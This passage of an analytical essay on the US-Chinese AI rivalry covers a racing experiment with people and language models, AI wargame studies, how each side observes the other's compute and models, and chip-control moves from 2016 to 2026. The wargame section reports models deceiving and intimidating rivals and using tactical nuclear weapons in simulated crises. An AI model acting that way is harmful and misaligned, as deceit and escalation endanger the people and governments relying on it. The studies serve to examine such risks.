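The company that had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. An unsafe move also earned 1.4 units more than a safe one, whatever the rival did. But at the end, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair. For example, a winner who played unsafe in three rounds out of nine under the 60 percent maximum had a 20 percent chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none.

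These rules make a tiny lead very valuable. Two players who always play safe for nine rounds tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them plays unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, the player's risk is only 10 percent, and expected earnings rise to about 99 units. The rival can restore the tie only by making an unsafe move too.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play safer under the 90 percent maximum than under the 60 percent one, and people who liked risky gambles to play unsafe more often. Neither prediction held. After the first round, participants chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time under both maximums, and their choice among six gambles did not predict how they played. A group the researchers added later, with a maximum of 10 percent, chose unsafe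 development 64 percent of the time, so people did respond to the risk, but only weakly.

### Copying the rival and falling behind

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 people made after the first round. A pattern found this way is weaker evidence than a prediction that comes true, because anyone who searches enough data will find some pattern by chance.

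The clearest pattern was that people tended to play unsafe after their rival had. When the two were roughly level and the player's own last move had been safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of about 0.61). That would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to about 65 percent.

Another analysis in the same study, which allows each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play, gives a smaller coefficient of 0.28, or an odds ratio of about 1.3, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both people happened to be reckless. But strangers matched at random can also become alike by reacting to each other, and this analysis would partly hide that. The true effect could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

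The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, which is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). Among players who had just made an unsafe move themselves, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to play unsafe again.

A laggard may also play unsafe for reasons other than fear. In this game a setback affects only winners, so a player who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 units a round at no risk. In the theoretical models, by contrast, a disaster harms everyone.

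Winners played unsafe more often than losers on average because of the game's rules. Both players complete the same number of rounds, so the one with more unsafe moves must finish ahead. This result therefore need not contradict the finding about laggards. Because a lead reflects past unsafe moves, it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from that of the player's habits. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results are associations, not causal effects. Experimenters could separate the two more cleanly by secretly replacing the rival with a program whose moves they chose at random.

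### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) compared these volunteers with seven language models, most of them small, cheap versions. Fernández Domingos and Han were co-authors. Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to each group's decisions to see which facts about the race best predicted the next move.

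| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Best predictor of an unsafe move, with its share of predictive weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk, which settled almost every move |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stood out |
| **People** | **56%** | **Rival's last move (48%)** |
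| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk (35%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move (34%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk (40%) |

GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but the rival's last move had only 7 percent of the predictive weight. Claude Sonnet 5 seemed to respond to its rival much as people did, but played unsafe less than half as often. Comparing only the averages would therefore make GPT-5.4-nano look like the more human of the two.

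Even Sonnet's resemblance is uncertain, because two copies of a model tend to act alike. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe on nearly every move when the maximum risk was 10 percent and on almost none when it was 90 percent. Both copies did this, so each one's moves predicted the other's even if neither was reacting to the other. Pham and colleagues note this problem for Opus, and the other models may have a milder form of it.

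Opus came closest to the switch from unsafe to safe play that theory predicts under the highest maximum risk. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of the race, in which players gradually adopt the strategies that earn more. Pham and colleagues report that, at the model's main settings, the rate of unsafe play is 99 percent under the lowest maximum risk, 98 percent under the middle one and 2 percent under the highest. Among people, the rates were 64, 56 and 56 percent. The model fits people's behavior better when its players choose almost at random, which is only weak support for it.

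People also differed much more from each other than the copies of any one model did. The researchers sorted all players' first five rounds into 11 common patterns and found all 11 among the volunteers. Two patterns covered all of Claude Opus 5's games and 93 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's. Governments or companies that took advice from the same model might therefore respond to a rival more uniformly than if they relied on human advisers, although a small game can only suggest this.

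The models' play depended heavily on how the researchers described them. When a sentence in the prompt said the company's executive liked risk rather than disliked it, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for risk made almost no difference to how they played. The comparison is imperfect because one is an instruction and the other a trait, but the result means that a model's apparent attitude to risk in such a game may reflect little more than its prompt.

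It is unclear whether the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven may have done much better, but until someone gives them the same test, it is safer to treat the table as a record of what they did than as evidence of strategy.

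The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players. In Richardson's equations, adding a third country can destabilise a race that would be stable between any two. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe more often in the larger races, between 84 and 87 percent of the time, but GPT-5-nano stayed between 16 and 27 percent with no steady trend. The payoffs and the length of the prompt changed with the number of players, so these races are a poor test of Richardson's idea.

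### Escalation in simulated nuclear crises

Other researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In the best-known early study, from January 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight nations. All five models escalated in some way and tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but concern about escalation predates them. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared people and language models in wargames, reports that when the US military first tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational" and the use of nuclear weapons increased.

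*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation in which newer models led two fictional nuclear powers through a crisis. Each model could act differently from its publicly stated intentions, and could remember when the other side's actions had shocked it. The models tried deception and intimidation, and they still used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the simulations.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected to see the same thing but at first did not. Their two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. In the first version of the game, the models set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to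 resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear war.

The instructions in the third version made Red a greedy state. Giving Red this ambition started a spiral, while giving it better weapons did not. Some of the escalation in such studies may come from the goals that the designers wrote. If so, that part is weak evidence of how models react to a frightened rival.

League and Dawson do not claim that much. They ran each version only a few times. In their game, unlike Payne's, the models also had no assigned goals at first and could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, and League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom they quote, offer another explanation, which is that models learn from text full of coercion and deterrence theory but with few examples of de-escalation. To separate the two explanations, someone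 would have to run the same game many times with different models and change one rule at a time. The best argument for using computers in these experiments is that they make so many runs affordable.

Matlin (2026) points out in *Position* that in many open-ended wargames a language model plays the countries and also decides the results of their moves. A crisis can then get worse because of the model's rulings as umpire, even if the players were cautious. Matlin thinks that nobody should use such games to guide policy without a documented case that they are safe for that purpose, and that they are better suited to finding faults in the models.

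### Games about the US-Chinese AI race

Players in the online race could respond to a rival only by moving faster, but a government could also try to slow the rival down. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force against the other's AI industry, either to secure a lead or to keep the other from reaching AGI first. Such an attack would be a reaction to something that does not exist yet, as the American preparations against a nationwide Soviet missile defence were, but it would carry a much more direct risk of war.

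RAND also uses Breakwater to study how players' beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND had only begun to play the game when it published the paper in April 2026, and it presents its first observations as hypotheses. These are useful for deciding what to study next, but they cannot be used to estimate the probability that either country would attack.

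An earlier set of RAND exercises suggests why those beliefs matter. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, asked participants how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI in a scenario called Two Moonshots. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Although the participants all had the same scenario, they disagreed about how much time was left, partly because they meant different things by AGI. A reaction can therefore depend as much on what people believe about the technology as on what the rival has done.

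Games with human players can also reveal a misreading as it happens, because the organisers can ask both sides what they meant. Historians often wait decades for the documents they need to compare what one side meant with what the other understood. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door simulation of a crisis between the two countries in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One simulation cannot show how common such misreadings are, but this one shows that they can happen between people who are trying to avoid them.

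It is harder to learn from a game which policy would have worked. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an American national security council led by people with one run by AI in a simulated conflict over Taiwan. The human council sent escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and told China that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war. The AI council was more cautious. The institute links both the human council's aggressiveness and the AI council's caution to the China team's eventual decision to invade. That decision could therefore fit either the spiral model, in which aggressiveness provokes a rival, or the deterrence model, in which caution emboldens it. Because Americans played the China team, the exercise may only show how Americans expect China to behave.

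Players in any game know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson note that games push them to act when a real leader might wait. The volunteers in the online race had even less at stake, only a few pounds each. They also decided alone and had no budget to defend or election to win, unlike the officials who shape a government's reaction. An experiment can still test one step of the action-reaction loop, such as whether people become reckless when a rival does. But the volunteers could see each of their rival's moves as soon as the round ended, while the US and Chinese governments can see much less of each other's AI development.

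## What the United States and China can observe of each other's AI

American officials can study many of China's best AI models directly, because Chinese companies publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and test the model privately for as long as they like. The leading American companies keep their weights secret, so Chinese testers have to send questions to the models over the internet, sometimes through resellers abroad. They get public versions with safeguards that block some uses.

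China can observe American computing power more easily than the United States can observe China's. American technology companies announce what they spend on data centres, whereas estimates of China's computing power depend partly on reports of smuggling.

### The visible signals

| Signal | What an observer can learn | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Released models and open weights | What a model can do, by direct test | Too low, if the developer has a better model in-house |
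| Benchmark scores (results on standard tests) | Rough rank and rate of progress | Too high, if the developer chose the tests |
| Research papers | Methods and expertise | Too high if one only counts papers, too low for companies that keep their best methods secret |
| Chip output and imports | How fast computing power can grow | Too high if one counts ordinary chips, too low if one misses smuggling and chips rented abroad |
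| Data centres | Power supply and likely number of chips, often well in advance | Either way, since the user may be a foreign company |
| Spending | Scale of effort | Too high, when companies announce more than they spend |
| Procurement notices | What an armed force wants to buy | Too high for what it has, too low for secret projects |
| Official plans | A government's priorities | Too high, if one takes an aim for an achievement |

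Which country ranks higher can depend on the signal. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index credited China with 41 percent of the top research papers, but the United States led in notable models, with 50 to China's 30.

Benchmark scores depend heavily on who picks the tests. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On its own tests, CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The model scored 97 percent on one mathematics contest, against 100 for the best American model, and 44 percent on a software test that CAISI had never published, against 78. CAISI's figure is more credible because it committed to its tests in advance, although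 it belongs to a rival government.

Percentages can mislead even when the tests are fair. The Stanford index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. In October the state newspaper's article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) gave a figure of about 3 percent and called it "the lowest on record". *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) explains that the 2.7 percent comes from Arena, a leaderboard that rates models by people's votes between pairs of answers. These ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. A model rated 1,460 is 2.7 percent behind one rated 1,500 and would win about 44 percent of the votes against it. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent, but the lower-rated model would still win about 44 percent of the votes.

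Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake the ambitions in China's official plans for achievements and its national resources for capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but lacks the advanced chips to use that power for AI. Reports of prominent researchers returning to China also give a false impression, since 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

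### Horinger and Colossus 2

Data centres are the part of AI that most resembles missile silos, because they are large, take about two years to build, and need cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The research group Epoch AI has used satellite photographs to follow a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia since builders cleared the land in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* explains how it dated each building. Streaks of colour over the cooling fans showed that the fans were turning, and cars parked outside one building suggested that staff had moved in. For another building, a local government announced that the acceptance paperwork was complete.

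To estimate the site's power use, Epoch AI measures the cooling equipment and works out how much heat it can remove. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this method gave a cooling capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings. The site's electrical substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, so the estimate is at least plausible. Epoch AI then estimates the number of chips from Huawei's sales.

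In November 2026 Epoch AI compared Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Such comparisons usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. The American figures below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger's share |
|---|---|---|---|
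| Power for computing, August 2026 | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| H100-equivalents, August 2026 | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |
| H100-equivalents projected for the following winter | 104,000 | 1,824,000 | 6% |

Horinger gets only about 40 percent as much computing from each megawatt, because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's. This is good evidence that China is short of chips, not electricity.

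The comparison covers only two sites. Anthropic and another company also use Colossus 2, and Chinese developers can spread their work over several sites or rent chips abroad. A photograph of a roof cannot show which chips are underneath, or whether they are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

Satellite images can expose exaggeration. Tom's Hardware reported that images of xAI's Colossus 2 data center showed enough cooling for only 350 megawatts when it was supposed to have reached a gigawatt. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles took longer to disprove because the Americans had few photographs to check them against.

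### Counting China's chips

China's total computing power is harder to estimate than a single site's. One estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is based on domestic production, imports, smuggling reports and rented foreign capacity, and comes to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk estimate is based on the work that Chinese chips do, such as running chatbots and surveillance systems, and comes to 2.8 million. The two analysts had not shared their results.

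The agreement between the two estimates depends on an uncertain assumption. The second estimate assumes that 20 percent of China's AI chips are in use at any moment, but its author thought anything from 10 to 30 percent was possible. The same method would give a total of 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated 4.6 million, including about 1 million chips that Chinese companies used remotely in other countries, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Some of the increase over ChinaTalk's figures may be real growth, but nobody outside can say how much.

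Chips rented abroad are easy to miss. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers there and fly home with it. Someone counting the chips inside China would have missed this project, and a map of the world's data centres would have shown the servers as Malaysian.

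Other counts overstate China's AI computing power. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that China makes 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips, but ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that such chips run cars and washing machines and cannot train a frontier model. Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, and Epoch AI expects their combined computing power in 2026 to be less than 4 percent of what Nvidia ships.

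### Seven months behind with a sixteenth of the compute

According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI's estimate of eight months is close. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute puts the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that the gap could widen to nine months. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is about seven months, give or take perhaps two or three.

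The gap in computing power is far larger. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that both figures can be right because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. In the past, a sixteenfold advantage in compute gave a lead of about 13 months, so a fourfold one would give about six and a half.

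The institute attributes the remaining six months or so to distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It estimates that distillation helps Chinese laboratories as much as quadrupling their chips would. The evidence for this figure is thin, and anyone who makes such an estimate already knows how large a gap needs explaining. According to ChinaTalk, followers also gain by using methods that the leader has already tested and by buying training data more cheaply a few months later.

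The seven-month figure indicates how soon China is likely to match a new American model. The 13-month figure is a better guide to how far behind China would be if it had no one to follow. Compute matters most for how many copies of a model a country can run and how many experiments its researchers can try.

### What remains hidden

| Hidden matter | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Observers underrate the rival's present capability or, once they suspect a secret model, imagine the worst |
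| Training methods | Observers misjudge what a model cost and whether the rival could build another |
| Military use | Observers assume that an army can use whatever its country's companies sell, or overlook secret projects |
| Stolen or copied capability | Observers overrate how fast the rival could advance alone |

Claims about how a model was trained are hard to check from the finished model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a very large model on 50,000 domestic chips. If that is true, American chip controls matter less than they seem to. But Chinese companies gain prestige from such claims, and a company that used smuggled chips has a strong reason to hide it.

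Copying is also hidden from everyone except the company whose model is being copied. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. A White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted in CNAS (2026), described deliberate "industrial-scale" copying, carried out mainly from China. The Chinese government rejects the accusation. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones because of copying and loopholes in the chip controls, but it competes with those laboratories. ChinaTalk accepts that copying matters a great deal but also credits China with important advances in efficiency. Americans who attributed all Chinese progress to copying would underestimate what Chinese researchers could do without it.

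Public models reveal something about military strength, because the Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on commercial models. Elbaum notes that a good model is only a precondition, since the armed forces still have to test it and fit it into their operations. Foreigners see little of this testing and integration.

### How long models stay secret

Deployment lag affects estimates of the model gap because Epoch AI dates models by public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would make it about nine months.

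The lag can also lead the two sides to different estimates of the gap between them. Suppose that American laboratories hold models for three months before release and Chinese ones for one month, and that the real gap is nine months. The gap between public models is then seven months. An American laboratory that compares its own unreleased model with the best public Chinese one will see a lead of ten months. A Chinese laboratory that compares its own unreleased model with the best public American one will think it is only six months behind. Each laboratory overestimates its own position even though it has read the available evidence correctly.

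Outside testers see models before the public does, but their view is incomplete. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026. It estimated that the model could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The uncertainty range was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, partly because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the UK's AI Security Institute later found a substantial difference between the early version it had first tested and the final one.

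Some laboratories have begun to disclose more. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI published a record of how well its successive base models predict text and agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI suggested that the text-prediction measure could help people understand progress and pace frontier development. A foreign government could use such figures to tell whether progress was speeding up before it saw the resulting models, but it would have to trust OpenAI's reporting.

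On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and did not name the algorithms. Chinese officials learned from the statement that American companies had an important capability, but they could not test the models or judge the extent of the capability.

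In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a lag of a few months would undermine pacing only in marginal cases. But today's lags are short partly because companies want to sell their models. A developer secretly breaking an agreement could hide its model for much longer.

### Why a release can look like a leap

Laboratories improve their models continuously but release them every few months. Suppose that a Chinese laboratory is always exactly six months behind the American frontier, which advances steadily in public, and that it releases its best model every six months. On the day of a release, the visible gap is six months. By the day before the next release, the gap has grown to 12 months, and the new model then cuts it back to six. The laboratory seems to have caught up by six months, although its actual lag has not changed.

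The method of measurement can also make the estimated gap jump. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes the choice analysts face when no American model has the same score as the Chinese one. If American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October, it is nine months behind the American model just below it and three months behind the one just above. A smooth line through the American scores would put it six months behind, which is usually the fairest estimate.

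In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and similar tasks. The next day Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The results were real, but they covered only part of what a frontier model can do. A week later the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. The institutes also tested whether models could turn 41 known software flaws into full control of a program. The best American models succeeded 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

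A government that sees such a release as a leap may expect another soon and act on that expectation. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* says that outsiders rarely learn how the two countries compare "until a development forces it into the open", as DeepSeek's R1 model did in January 2025.

### Is AI easier to observe than missiles?

There is a good case that AI is easier for rivals to observe than missiles were. An American official can download a Chinese model on the day of its release and test it, whereas nobody in Washington could buy a Soviet missile to test at the time of the missile gap. Companies also publish papers and advertise their results because they need customers, staff and investors. Several groups publish estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models, and most of their figures are within a few months of each other.

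The estimates use many of the same benchmarks and release dates, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Missiles were also easier to assess than AI is. Once satellites had found the silos, analysts could count them, and each silo held one missile whose range hardly changed from month to month. A model is a file that its owner can copy, improve with new software, or make more capable by giving it more computing time. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", and warn that two governments may therefore reach different conclusions about which of them is ahead. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities, while military and civilian AI are often functionally identical.

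AI is therefore easier to observe than missiles were in one respect and harder in another. Governments know a good deal about what a rival's AI could do several months ago, and can see from construction sites roughly how much computing power the rival will have next year. They know much less about its best current model or how its armed forces are using older ones. Wohlstetter similarly found that American analysts forecast Soviet silos well only once construction had begun.

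This visibility also depends on companies continuing to sell their best models promptly. Elbaum proposes giving the Pentagon exclusive use of breakthrough models for a period before their public release. That might preserve an American advantage, but it would lengthen the deployment lag and give Chinese officials reason to assume that the US military had already had every new American model for months.

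## Moves and countermoves over AI chips and models, 2016 to 2026

Many people trace the start of the US-Chinese rivalry over AI to a match of the board game Go in March 2016, in which AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. That October the Obama White House published reports on AI that included a national research strategy. In July 2017 China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had once run Google's business in China, later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment".

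China had started earlier, although the order of these events suggests a reaction. Its planning agency issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016, five months before the White House reports, and its 2015 industrial policy, Made in China 2025, already prioritised chips and robots. AlphaGo and the American reports probably made AI a higher priority for China, which already had plans for it. Justin Brown, in *An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics*, examined the speeches and plans of those years and concluded that the competition was not yet a security dilemma, though it could become one if AI soon gave attackers an advantage.

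### The chip controls of 2022

Many Americans took the 2017 plan as a challenge. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission said that the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that China could overtake it within a decade. It recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. The commission was partly answering China's goal for 2030, but it also wanted to modernise armed forces that were slow to adopt software, which would have made sense even without a rival.

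The Biden administration soon wanted a lead of more than two generations. In September 2022, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

According to Kot, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described a narrower purpose for the controls, which was to undermine China's military capacity, not to separate the two economies. Kot also quotes a chip industry expert who said that such rules would have sounded like an act of war five years earlier. The Commerce Department tightened the controls in October 2023 for a new reason. ChatGPT had appeared, and Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes the department's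 main concern as keeping American leadership in AI. The department had also seen Chinese buyers getting restricted chips through third countries.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that China views the American controls as an effort to contain Chinese AI, preserve American hegemony and deny China a legitimate right to technological progress. Sullivan's speech gave Chinese officials good grounds for believing at least the first two. They could still accept the military explanation, since a government can intend the same rule both to weaken a rival's army and to keep a commercial lead.

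China's direct responses were modest at first. It complained to the World Trade Organization, barred chips made by the American company Micron from critical infrastructure in May 2023, and that August began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024 it banned exports of both metals to the United States, a day after Washington tightened the chip controls again.

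China's larger response was to make more of its own chips. The 2022 controls strengthened this policy but did not start it. China had set up a national chip fund in 2014, and American sanctions on Huawei in 2019 had shown how dangerous it could be to depend on American technology.

### The "Manhattan Project-like program"

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely read the commission's report and found no evidence in it for that claim.

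The commission was reacting to a Chinese programme that might not have existed, like the Americans who had feared a German bomb. Those Americans had more evidence, because they knew that Germany was collecting heavy water. But the commission could defend its advice without showing that China was racing. If AGI would decide the balance of power, the United States might want it first even if nobody else was trying to build it. Congress did not create the programme the commission recommended.

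### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Investors were reacting mainly to a number DeepSeek had published in December about V3, R1's base model.

DeepSeek said that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. American companies were spending billions, so the figure made it seem that a Chinese company had almost caught up for a thousandth of the price, a comparison DeepSeek's own technical report warned against. The report said the figure covered only the official training and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure was also a notional rent, not the price of the chips. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that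 DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

Some said R1 proved that the chip controls had failed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in the price of training, and that the controls now mattered more. The H800 supports part of his case. Nvidia designed it to comply with the 2022 rules, and the United States did not ban its sale to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek could have bought the chips legally. R1 is therefore evidence that the first rules had a gap, but not evidence of whether stricter rules would work.

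President Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Leaders of the House committee on China asked the government to restrict the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia was still allowed to sell in China, and in April 2025 the government did. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several analysts took DeepSeek's success as a reason to hold China back with export controls rather than for the United States to speed up.

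DeepSeek probably did not intend R1 as a move against the United States. It was a private company owned by a Chinese hedge fund, and it published a model when it had a good one.

### Two action plans in July 2025

On 23 July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Three days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China published a plan for global AI governance and proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI.

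Existing schedules explain why the Chinese plan came out three days after the American one, even though it looks like a reply. In January Trump had given officials 180 days to write the American plan, which made it due in late July, and the Shanghai conference takes place every July. China may have adjusted its message in those three days, but it could hardly have written the whole plan. The two plans could also differ in tone even if both countries had the same aims, because the country that is ahead gains from winning and the one behind gains from rules that share the technology.

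### The affiliates rule and rare earths

The clearest case of action and reaction in the sequence began on 29 September 2025, when the United States extended its restrictions on listed Chinese companies to any subsidiary in which they owned at least half. Liu (2025), in *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure*, reported that the change could affect tens of thousands of companies. The Commerce Department said it was closing a loophole. China's Commerce Ministry called the rule "extremely malicious" and promised to respond.

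Ten days later China greatly expanded its controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. According to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026), the new rules covered five more elements and dozens of refining technologies, required special scrutiny of uses in chips, and applied to foreign producers who used Chinese materials. On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year (Federal Register, 2025).

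The announcement in Beijing was surely a reaction, but ten days is a short time to write rules of that scope. China had probably prepared them earlier and waited for a suitable occasion. The American rule and the coming talks with Trump both provided one. The American rule was not a response to any new Chinese move. A House committee had asked for such a change in 2023 because listed companies could get round the controls by reorganising. The committee cited Honor, a phone brand that Huawei had sold after the United States put Huawei on the list.

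The exchange also hurt both sides quickly. Each could undo its own part with a signature, which is easier than reversing the construction of chip factories or the training of engineers.

### The chips that China declined

If China was building its own chips only because it could not buy American ones, American offers to sell chips to China should have slowed that work. Trump made two such offers in 2025. In July he allowed sales of the H20 again, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. In December he offered the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a quarter of Nvidia's revenue from the sales.

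In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that the government would refuse sales of certain advanced chips to China with a case-by-case review. The rule capped a chip's shipments to China at half of what its maker shipped to American customers. When Trump visited Beijing in May, none of the ten Chinese buyers that Washington had approved had received an H200, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026).

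China had meanwhile tightened its own rules. On 5 November 2025, six days after the Busan truce, it told operators of new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. In December it began requiring chipmakers that were adding capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers.

These decisions show that China's drive for self-sufficiency no longer depended on each American move, if it ever had. The drive was still related to the United States, because a buyer whose supplier has cut it off once and might do so again has a reason to find another, even while the first is willing to sell. In Richardson's equations, a country's forces shrink again when its rival's do, but China's distrust continued after the United States lifted the restriction that had helped to cause it.

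### China's draft controls on AI models

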